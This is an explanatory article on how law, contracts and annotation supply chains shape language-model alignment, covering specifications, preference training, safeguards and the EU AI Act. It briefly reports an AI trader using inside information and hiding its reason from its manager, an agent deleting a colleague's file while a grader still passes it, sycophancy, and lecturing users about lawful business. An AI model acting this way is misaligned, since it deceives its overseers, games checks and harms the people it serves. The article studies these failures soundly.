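# How Law and Infrastructure Shape AI Alignment Procedures

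## Alignment procedures, and how law and infrastructure reach them

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. It has a normative part, deciding how the system should act, and a technical part, getting it to act that way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also uses this division. For the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, alignment has become a series of fairly standard procedures. Developers write down how a model should behave, train it on examples and on judgements of its answers, add protections, test the result and monitor it in use. Statutes, courts, customers, hired workers, data and computing systems influence these procedures at different points.

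### Making an aligned model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to the data summary it published under EU law. Because prediction is the only goal at this stage, the resulting base model also reproduces misinformation and abuse from its data, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Developers correct this mostly in later stages, called post-training, though OpenAI counts changes to the pretraining data among its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra.

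A developer needs some account of good behaviour to train a model towards it, and a behaviour specification is that account in writing. OpenAI has published its specification, the Model Spec, since 2024. Its core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source. A hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, but a user can override a default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that staff from research, product, policy, legal and other departments give input. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

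OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers and leaves training recipes out of it. Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude, which uses it to produce practice conversations and to rank possible replies for later training. A regulator who asked both companies for their specifications would therefore get a policy statement from OpenAI and something closer to training material from Anthropic.

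Next, staff, contractors or other models write prompts with good replies, and engineers train the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). This teaches form more than judgement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that had to learn to search by trial and reward. Its queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check and got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from. After training on a few hundred well-formed examples, some of its attempts passed and others failed, and it could start learning. The mix of examples matters too. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the training tokens, because they are so long. Anthropic has experimented with an earlier step, training a base model on machine-written stories and documents about Claude before it sees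 any chat transcripts.

To teach a model which of two acceptable answers is better, developers collect preference data. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a judge compares them. The judge may be a person, sometimes recruited through a crowdwork platform, or another AI model. AI judges are easier to scale than human ones, but the trained model may inherit their biases. Engineers then train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the judge's choice, and use its scores in reinforcement learning, where the main model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

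Much of the newest training needs no preference data, because in mathematics, coding and many agent tasks (where a model uses tools over many steps), a program can check the result. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for this kind of work. *Rufus-Air* still uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, but as the last of eight stages, to improve the open-ended quality that no program can verify. A rule about how companies select or treat human raters would therefore mainly affect that last stage, because software does much of the grading in the others.

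Training leaves gaps, so developers add safeguards. OpenAI describes layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen traffic, and offline detection of abusers. Such layers can turn one model into two products, as when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 on the same underlying model, with safety classifiers on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger and like the older Opus 4.8 when they do.

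Before release, the developer's own teams and sometimes external evaluators test the model. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra as from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After release, automated monitors and staff look for misuse and misbehaviour, and the developer can return to an earlier step in response to what they find. Chan (2026) notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after noticing that the model flattered users (sycophancy), which conflicted with its Model Spec.

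A published specification is good evidence of what a developer wants but only rough evidence of how its model behaves, because models still depart from the specification after going through these procedures. When OpenAI scored its models against the Model Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI attributes the shortfall to training, which lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise in ways nobody intended.

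### The infrastructure underneath

Socio-technical infrastructure here means the people, organisations, data, software and computers on which these steps depend. It includes annotators and the platforms that pay them, judge models, test environments, usage logs and the machines that run the training. Infrastructure supplies what the procedures need, but it also limits what they can do. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a comparison form that records only which answer won may hide how strongly the annotator preferred it, so the reward model cannot learn the strength of that preference.

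Control over the infrastructure is often split. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes a company that sells a consumer device with a built-in language model. The seller may control the user interactions used for later fine-tuning, while the model's developer controls the alignment algorithm, so both shape the finished product's behaviour without seeing the whole of it.

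### Four legal channels

Law reaches these steps in four ways.

A content rule governs what a model may or must output or do. For example, a statute might forbid chatbots to give children instructions for self-harm. The developer has to turn the rule into a line of the specification, a set of training examples or a filter, and a regulator can check the result by looking at outputs.

A process duty governs the procedure, whatever the model outputs. *Annex XI* of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, must also describe their adversarial testing and their "alignment and fine-tuning" where these apply. A provider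 could comply with the annex even if its model behaved badly, as long as it accurately described how it made the model.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signatories commit to reporting the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Chan argues that this reporting is meant to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a developer's precautions fit the risks, and that the Code therefore requires detail only where it could change those risks significantly. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists refusal training, filtering and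 continuous monitoring among the measures that signatories should build in, but developers still decide most of what their models refuse.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. In such arrangements, a fact may be non-verifiable, meaning that the parties know it but a court or regulator cannot confirm it. Documentation duties address this difficulty, but they do much less to answer LaCroix's central question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

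Liability law lets someone sue after an injury, and a court then decides whether the developer must pay. Even if no court has prescribed a procedure beforehand, liability affects alignment because companies anticipate lawsuits and change their training, safeguards or records to avoid what a judge might later find careless.

A contract condition is a term that a customer or supplier attaches to a deal. Sarkar and Faik list "contractual arrangements" among the governance decisions in alignment. In their hypothetical example, a university buys a tutoring system under a long-term contract that leaves the vendor in control of the preference data, safety principles and benchmarks, and gives the university control of the system prompt and access settings. If the university later wants a tutor that holds back answers, it can request this in the prompt, but it cannot retrain the model.

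Several firms may contribute to one system, so the law must also specify which of them has a given duty. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides these firms into providers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

All four channels bind people and organisations. Kolt and colleagues distinguish regulating developers from legal alignment, which is designing a model that itself follows the law. Either can exist without the other. A developer may train a model to respect copyright when it builds a website, whether or not copyright law applies to the model. A developer that files every required document may still have a model that helps users break the law.

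Sarkar and Faik group the decisions behind alignment under three headings from an earlier survey: learning from feedback, assurance and governance. The table below arranges those decisions by pipeline step, with some additions, and lists the relevant law and infrastructure beside them.

| Step | Decision | Legal influence | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | Which legal and ethical principles to adopt; which instruction wins in a conflict; what to refuse | Content rules; the Code of Practice's reporting commitment | Policy, legal and research staff; public feedback |
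| Example answers | Who or what writes them; the mix of subjects | AI Act duty to document where data came from and how the provider curated it | Writers, older models, data-cleaning software |
| Preference data | Annotators' background and expertise; human or AI judges; how to settle disagreements | The same documentation duty; contracts with annotation suppliers | Annotators, crowdwork platforms, judge models |
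| Reward model | Which judgements to learn from; quality checks | Duty to document what the model is designed to optimise for | Preference datasets, engineers, computers |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned scores or programmed checks; how far the model may drift | Duty to document training methods and, for systemic-risk models, alignment work | Large computing clusters, test environments |
| Safeguards | What to block, for whom, and at which layer | Content rules; Code measures on filtering and refusals; liability | Classifiers, serving software, security staff |
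| Testing before release | Which benchmarks; who tests; what result is good enough | Duty to describe evaluations and adversarial tests; contract conditions | Test suites, simulations, external evaluators |
| Monitoring after release | What to log; which harms come first; who is accountable | Code commitment to update risk reports; liability | Usage logs, monitoring models, complaint channels |

### Asking why an organisation chose as it did

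A table of decisions leaves out the reasons for them, and published research rarely gives those reasons either. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 computational linguistics papers on the social side of alignment. Annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". The papers also rarely gave a theoretical justification for their design choices. Companies may record their reasoning more fully than researchers do in print, but outsiders seldom see those records.

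Sarkar and Faik use institutional logics, a theory from organisation studies. An institutional logic is a shared pattern of beliefs and practices that tells people in a sphere of society which choices are reasonable or legitimate. The theory describes ideal types, and four of them matter most for AI companies. Under the market logic, choices are justified by the share price, and strategy aims at profit. Under the state logic, choices are justified by democratic participation and the good of the community; under the profession logic, by personal expertise and the standards of professional associations; and under the corporation logic, by the company's market position and the authority of top management. A developer might replace human annotators with an AI judge because the judge is cheaper (market), because specialists found its ratings more consistent (profession), because managers wanted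 the work in-house (corporation), or because a regulator expected traceable records (state). The procedure looks the same from outside in all four cases, but different things would make the developer reverse it.

Sarkar and Faik call analysis that exposes these institutional reasons "structural transparency", and offer it as a complement to the usual disclosures about data and models. An analyst first identifies which logics guide the decisions, by matching practices to the ideal types, counting telltale phrases such as "value for money" in company documents, or interviewing people. The analyst then distinguishes a hybrid logic, where a second set of reasons constrains decisions, from a hijacked one, where the organisation only borrows the vocabulary. To do this, the analyst looks at whether the second logic lasts over time, whether it shapes core practices, and whether the organisation has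 a credible way of settling conflicts between the two logics. The remaining steps trace how the aligned system disturbs other fields, how the organisation absorbs outside pressure, and which harms are likely to follow.

The method's only illustration is the imaginary tutoring contract, and it is shaky. Sarkar and Faik judge the university's mix of professional and market reasons to be a true hybrid, partly because the contract is long. But the contract's length is evidence that the purchase will last, and little evidence that teaching standards will keep guiding decisions. In the same story, official statements present the system as a complement to human tutors while internal planning documents include expected savings on graduate labour, which looks much like a hijacked logic. Sarkar and Faik also introduce the phrase-counting technique but don't use it, instead matching the case to the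 ideal types by hand. They call the example "only an initial demonstration" and ask for a real case study. Until someone does one, we can't know whether two analysts with the same facts would reach the same verdict.

Any claim that a law changed an alignment procedure should be tested by asking whether developers would have done the same without it. Behaviour specifications are one example. Anthropic has trained models on written principles since 2023, OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and Chan describes the Code of Practice as formalising what developers were already doing. Finding a specification in a signatory's report therefore does not show that the Code produced it. Law may still have played a part, since one of the three goals at the head of the Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which could refer to regulators, customers and public opinion.

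## Writing legal rules into a model's behaviour specification

A developer can put a legal rule into its behaviour specification in a few words. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* contains a rule from 2024 that begins "Comply with applicable laws" and tells the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In the example beneath it, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting and the model declines. The rule affects a model's behaviour only if someone uses it to train, steer or grade the model.

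### How a sentence changes a model

OpenAI intended the first draft of its specification, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for researchers and for the labellers who produce preference data. A labeller comparing two answers to the shoplifting question, one that gives tips and one that refuses, consults the guideline and marks the refusal as better. Training on these labels makes refusals more likely, and the main model never has to see the guideline. It learns the labellers' understanding of the guideline, including their guesses about cases the text leaves open, such as a shopkeeper who wants to know how thieves work.

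An AI judge can do the same job if the sentence is in its prompt. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A sentence alone is a poor grading standard, so OpenAI adds decision rubrics and paired examples to the Model Spec. The rubric for an agent about to act, for instance, favours reversible steps and actions proportionate to the goal. In one paired example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer opens with ethical questions about the industry. Training on this pair teaches a model not to lecture people about a lawful business such as selling tobacco.

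A developer can also have the model reason about the rule before it answers. In deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI published in 2024, engineers train a model on reasoning that cites the relevant policy, so that it later recalls the policy and reasons through it. OpenAI considers this helpful but incomplete. Developers can instead put the rule in the system prompt, which Kolt and colleagues expect to cost much less than retraining. When a statute changes, an engineer can replace a paragraph in the prompt faster than labellers can redo their ratings. Compliance then depends on how well the model interprets the law.

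Whichever way a developer adds a rule, someone has to check the model's behaviour against the specification's text. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *SpecEval*. They broke developers' specifications into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had models judge the answers, including models from the company being tested. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A company's own model is likely to be a lenient judge, because it may misread a rule in the same way as the model it is grading, so the failures it does report are hard to dismiss.

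### Law in the Model Spec and in Claude's constitution

OpenAI has kept compliance with the law among the highest-level rules of its Model Spec through several rewrites. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Comply with applicable laws" among these rules in the February 2025 version. By October of that year, OpenAI (2025) called this level "root" and described its rules, which developers and users cannot override, as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could "violate laws".

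The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the text around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The description of the root level now puts more weight on "violating applicable laws" and on exposing private information, and less on physical harm, which Mowshowitz thinks is a change for the worse.

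Anthropic's 2023 constitution borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic instead asks Claude to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would, and to weigh the rule of law alongside other considerations such as privacy and personal autonomy. A few prohibitions, including one on generating child sexual abuse material, are absolute and exempt from this weighing. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help a business act illegally against the business's own users, even if the business instructs it to.

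Both approaches should produce a refusal when someone wants help with a robbery, but the results could differ for a trivial offence that harms nobody. Under OpenAI's root-level rule, no user can authorise the model to break the law, whereas a model that weighs considerations, as Anthropic's does, might help because the offence is so minor. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict and test, while Anthropic's depends more on the model's judgement, which is harder to audit from outside.

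Unjust laws are a harder case for both. OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz reports as unchanged in 2026, rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. If a statute required such help, the duty to obey the law would conflict with the red line. Under the October 2025 text, the model should default to inaction when root-level principles conflict, so it would probably refuse. Anthropic addresses the problem more directly. It reasons that conscience and professional decency act as a backstop in human institutions when the law permits something terrible or itself deteriorates, and it wants Claude's values to do the same. This gives Claude a reason to refuse even where no other written rule applies, but it leaves a company's model to judge when a legal system has gone wrong.

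OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that legality can depend on where the developer and the user are. It later promised that localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override anything above the weakest level of the Model Spec, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promised to be open about significant changes made for local laws, especially where they could affect fundamental rights. The legal exception is large, because a default that users can rely on in one country, such as objectivity, may be overridden in another to comply with its statutes. Chinese rules on political content are the obvious example. US federal purchasing terms on political neutrality affect the same default through contracts. Under Anthropic's professional standard, Claude has to work out from the context which laws are relevant.

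### The nudification ban, from statute to test

Nudification software turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for this purpose and for generating child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July. A developer has to turn the ban into instructions a model can apply. For an adult, the main questions are whether the picture shows a recognisable person naked or in a sexual situation, and whether that person agreed. Consent is irrelevant if the person is a child, which makes age the deciding question.

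OpenAI's specification already listed the creation of child sexual abuse material among its red lines in October 2025, well before the amendment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August, which mainly concerned teenagers' relationships with the model, false premises in questions and how the model describes its own limits. The October revision did not change the red lines. So the ban did not produce this clause, though it may have given OpenAI another reason to enforce it.

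The red lines do not name fake nudes of adults. The nearest provisions are a general commitment to privacy and the root-level concern with applicable laws, and a developer that relied on those would be trusting the model to know about the ban and apply it. A specific clause would be safer, but it would have to deal with consent. As OpenAI observes, a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. If a user uploads a photograph and says that its subject agreed, the model cannot check. A workable clause therefore has to be broader than the statute and require the model to refuse sexual edits of any recognisable person, even when users want an edited picture of themselves.

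Training data for such a clause can be entirely lawful. Writers compose prohibited requests, some disguised as a series of innocent clothing changes, and pair each with a refusal. They also need similar requests that the model should accept, such as creating a medical illustration or removing a person's jacket in a catalogue photograph. Without these, the model may learn to refuse anything involving a body. Developers of image generators can also remove nudity from the training pictures, which makes the model less able to produce it.

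An output classifier then screens the finished picture before the user sees it. Some classifiers already borrow their categories from law. For example, Meta's Llama Guard, which Kolt and colleagues cite, uses a hazard list that includes violent crime and defamation. For adults, a developer can train a nudity detector on lawful images and check whether the face matches the photograph that the user uploaded. A detector for sexual images of children is harder to train because the obvious training images are illegal, and a company generally cannot collect them. Digital fingerprints of known abuse images help to clean training data, but a newly generated picture matches none of them. One workaround combines a nudity detector with a separate age estimator, each trained on lawful pictures, but it will misjudge some adults who look young and some teenagers who look older.

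The law limits how evaluators can test compliance with it. To test the rule on adults, evaluators can photograph consenting volunteers, try to get past the safeguards, and count both the fakes that get through and the lawful edits that the system blocks. An evaluator who gets past the safeguards when testing the rule on children has made an illegal image, which is a crime in Britain and many other countries even if the purpose was to test a safeguard. Lawful tests therefore have to stop before an image is produced. Evaluators can check whether the model refuses a written request or the input filter catches it, but they cannot switch the safeguards off and count how often the underlying model would comply. Without that count, a developer cannot tell how much depends on the safeguards, or whether the model is incapable of producing the material or just hasn't been pushed hard enough.

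In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child abuse images. Authorised testers could then run these tests before a model's release without committing an offence. The government also wanted the scheme to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The proposal did not require developers to submit their models for testing. UK authorisation also would not protect evaluators working under another country's criminal law, so a company that sells the same model in London and Paris might be able to test it this way only in London.

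### Law as content, method and structure

A ban like this supplies content by specifying what the model should avoid. Kolt and colleagues treat content as one of three pathways to legal alignment. The other two use law's methods of interpretation and its ways of structuring relationships between people.

A developer that writes legal rules into a model's specification has to choose which areas of law count, which courts' interpretations to follow, and whether the model must comply with certainty or only with high probability. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose this approach under the name "law-following AI". Under current law, an AI agent cannot owe legal duties. Developers can instead train the agent to behave as a law-abiding human would in its position, or legislators can place duties on the agent itself. California's and New York's frontier AI statutes already use the human comparison,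 listing among their risks conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

Most tests of legal ability, such as bar exams, measure whether a model knows the law, but a model may know a rule and still break it. Scheurer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated firm whose management did not allow insider trading. Given an inside tip while under pressure to perform, the model repeatedly traded on it and hid the reason from its manager. The experiment is evidence that this failure can happen, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often it happens now. Lichkovski and colleagues (2025) built a broader test around EU law. They give agents harmless-looking requests that can be carried out lawfully or unlawfully, then compare the agents' actions with a rubric that cites the legislation. They also test whether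 adding the relevant provisions to the system prompt improves compliance, which a developer would need to know before choosing this cheaper option over retraining.

Legal methods are useful when a clause is vague. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system instructed to "respect privacy" and a user who wants it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts using public posts. Two careful readers could disagree about what the instruction requires. A study by He and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of disagreement in the natural-language principles that Constitutional AI uses. A panel of AI models, standing in for reasonable readers, judged 5,000 scenarios against the principles. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. When the panel disagrees about whether an answer follows a principle, the outcome depends on which model the developer happens to use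 as the judge in training.

He et al. tested two remedies from legal practice. The first revises an ambiguous rule until the model judges agree more often, much as an agency redrafts a regulation. The second keeps the rule's wording but tells the judges how to read it, as courts do with canons of construction, the standard maxims for interpreting unclear text. Both significantly improved agreement. OpenAI similarly wants the Model Spec to be clear enough that one reader can recognise whether another's answer to a realistic prompt complies with it. But agreement is only part of good interpretation. Models trained on similar data may agree on a bad reading, and a redraft that removes disagreement may also change what the rule requires. A developer can make such a change in an afternoon, whereas an agency would usually have to publish the draft and take comments.

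*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) illustrates law as structure with a user who tells ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The top-rated room costs $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs far less. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would require the assistant to stay within its authority and put the user first, so it should not pick the hotel that pays OpenAI a higher commission. Contract law provides ways to fill in unstated terms from past dealings and commercial custom. Criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

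These constraints are sensible, but they aren't enough to choose between the two hotels. The choice depends on whether the user is going to the race, and agency law sometimes requires an agent in this position to ask. Boeglin replies that asking is not always possible, and that an assistant that always asks is not much use. OpenAI's October 2026 text has comparable provisions, which may or may not come from law. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

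### Whether law is a good target

The main argument for aligning models to law is that laws are made with far more public involvement than companies' behaviour specifications. In a working democracy, legislators answer to voters, courts give reasons, and people who dislike a rule can campaign to change it. Kolt and colleagues add that law comes with a vast record of decided cases, while a specification has a few worked examples, and that a target based on law updates automatically when a legislature amends a statute. The argument about public involvement is strongest when a developer obeys a clear rule such as the nudification ban. It weakens as the developer makes more of its own choices about which laws to include and how to read them, because voters had no say in those choices.

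The law also fails to prohibit much harmful conduct. Flattering a user into a bad decision is usually legal. Some conduct is harmless at human speed but damaging when thousands of AI agents do it at once, which legislators did not have in mind. Other laws are too strict to follow to the letter. Lawmakers expect imperfect enforcement, and most people would forgive a driver for speeding to a hospital, but a car built never to exceed the speed limit could not make that exception.

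Kolt and colleagues reply that law is a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Developers can add honesty, kindness or anything else on top. This answers the complaint about gaps well, because a minimum standard doesn't have to cover everything, but it does not answer the complaint about unjust law. Kolt and colleagues accept that a robustly aligned system would refuse to comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Obeying those laws is not necessary for safe and ethical AI, so the lower bound holds only for laws that pass some further moral test. At present the developer would set that test, yet developers' lack of public authority was the reason for turning to law.

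Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible standard for such cases. This is better than letting each company decide for itself, because the text is public and many states have accepted it. But the text is also highly abstract, so it brings back the problem of ambiguous principles. They also recognise that a model that picks which laws to obey could itself damage the rule of law. A narrow list of exceptions for grave abuses seems easier to defend than letting the model judge any law, though it would miss laws whose harm is less obvious, such as a tax designed to burden a minority with no political power.

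Many legal rules are also hard to write into a specification because they depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires that someone knew a statement was false and meant to deceive. There is no agreed way to establish what a model knew or intended, and its written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted. Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI by objective standards, such as whether its behaviour was reasonable, regardless of intention. A specification could similarly forbid all false statements about a product. That rule is testable, but it also forbids honest mistakes that the law of fraud would excuse.

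A legal minimum standard for a model's behaviour is least helpful when two legal systems set different minimums. Suppose a user in one country tells an agent on a server in a second country to publish something about a person in a third, and the publication is lawful in only two of the three. If models obeyed the strictest law everywhere, the most restrictive government would decide what everyone may read. Kolt and colleagues propose giving models location data, searchable databases of local law and rules in the system prompt, and testing whether they identify the right jurisdiction. These tools work only after someone has decided whether the location of the user, the server or the affected person should determine which law applies. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that decision.

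## The people and data behind preference training

A behaviour specification leaves many close cases undecided. In preference training, people settle those cases by comparing a model's answers one pair at a time. They often work for someone other than the developer, and some never learn whose model they are rating.

### The supply chain in 2026

Developers buy much of this work from data vendors. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* counts at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, based on company publications, press reports and union statements. Some, such as Appen and Sama, are outsourcing companies that employ or contract raters. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where freelancers take tasks as they appear. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) puts the workforce of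 Outlier, Scale AI's platform, at 900,000.

Vendors also sell expertise. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a less financially secure workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work on the side. A dataset of "expert" judgements therefore draws heavily on experts who need the money or have the time, and they may judge differently from colleagues who never apply.

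凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a worker it calls Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT and joined Mercor, which reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She and several hundred others invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Managers called the customer only "the client". They paused the project two days after she started, then cancelled it. On her next project, she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English, and a rater like Katya has much less idea how friendly a reply sounds to them than how friendly it sounds to her.

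Katya's lists of criteria are used in a newer kind of training. A program can't check whether advertising copy is good the way it can check whether code runs, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like. A judge model can then grade each attempt against the list. Other suppliers build training environments, such as a mock online shop with a set of tasks and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. Anything the builder leaves out of the grader has no effect on training. For example, if the grader checks only whether an invoice is correct, an agent that deletes a colleague's file while filling it in correctly still gets full marks.

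Vendors can also tell from the tasks what a developer wants its next model to do well. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep its priorities from Meta. Google had reportedly supplied about a fifth of Scale AI's income. A developer that changes vendors also changes its raters, so the answers its model learns to prefer may shift even if the guidelines stay the same.

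### Applying a rule or giving a view

A developer has to decide what to ask raters to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two options. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a rule someone else wrote, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey.

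They tested the difference with 200 Twitter posts and three groups of 20 raters. The first group applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, the second answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and the third had only a short definition. Average agreement was 94% with the detailed guidelines, 74% for personal views and 73% with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15. So the short definition produced no more agreement than having no rule, probably because raters used their own opinions to decide what it didn't cover.

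Legal rules mostly call for prescriptive annotation. When raters apply the EU's nudification ban, their personal views on fake nudes are irrelevant, and disagreement suggests that a rater was careless or a guideline was unclear. Descriptive annotation suits questions that the specification leaves open, such as how blunt a model should be. Disagreement is then part of the result, and the developer has to name the population whose views it wants. In their review of 281 papers, Dönmez and Falenska also found that target populations were "frequently underdefined".

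Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a rater's opinion should count. Raters may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took the first approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Both companies could truthfully report that they trained on human judgements of helpfulness, but that description would not show whether the judgements reflected the researchers' preferences or the crowdworkers' own.

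Coyne warns most sharply about companies that claim public or expert backing for a model while screening out raters who disagree with their staff. Such a company appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control.

Many guidelines still leave the criteria vague. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) attributes this partly to a reluctance to tell domain experts how to judge, but notes that experts also take shortcuts, for instance when assessing citations. One compromise is to prescribe the procedure and let raters decide the verdict. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters had to read two reports in full and compare them on four dimensions before choosing, but they could weigh the dimensions as they liked. The fixed order guards against skimming, but the model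 still learns how those 16 people weighed the dimensions.

### From ratings to rewards

To turn comparisons into scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

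P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a predicted share of 50% of raters who prefer A, and a gap of 2 in A's favor gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a user asks how shoplifters defeat security tags, and raters compare an answer that refuses with one that explains. In group 1, 90% of raters prefer the refusal, but in group 2 only 20% do. If a vendor draws 70% of its raters from group 1 and 30% from group 2, the pooled share preferring the refusal is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, and the reward gap in favor of refusing is ln(0.69 / 0.31) = +0.80. With a 30/70 split, the share is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% and the gap is −0.36. Changing the mix of raters therefore changes whether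 the model is trained to refuse or explain, even though the guidelines and each rater's preferences stay the same. The switch happens when group 1 makes up three-sevenths of the pool, about 43%.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the result. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, optimal training multiplies the starting odds of a refusal by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If a model starts out refusing half the time and β is 0.1, a common choice, the first pool yields about 2,980 refusals for every explanation, and the second yields about 38 explanations for every refusal. Real training runs stop short of this limit, but a preference that 31% of raters hold can still almost disappear from the model's behaviour.

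The reward model can also learn a stronger preference than the raters had, depending on how the developer settles disagreements. If three raters from the first pool judge each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, refusals win 77% of the time and the gap grows from +0.80 to +1.22.

### How much the choice of raters matters

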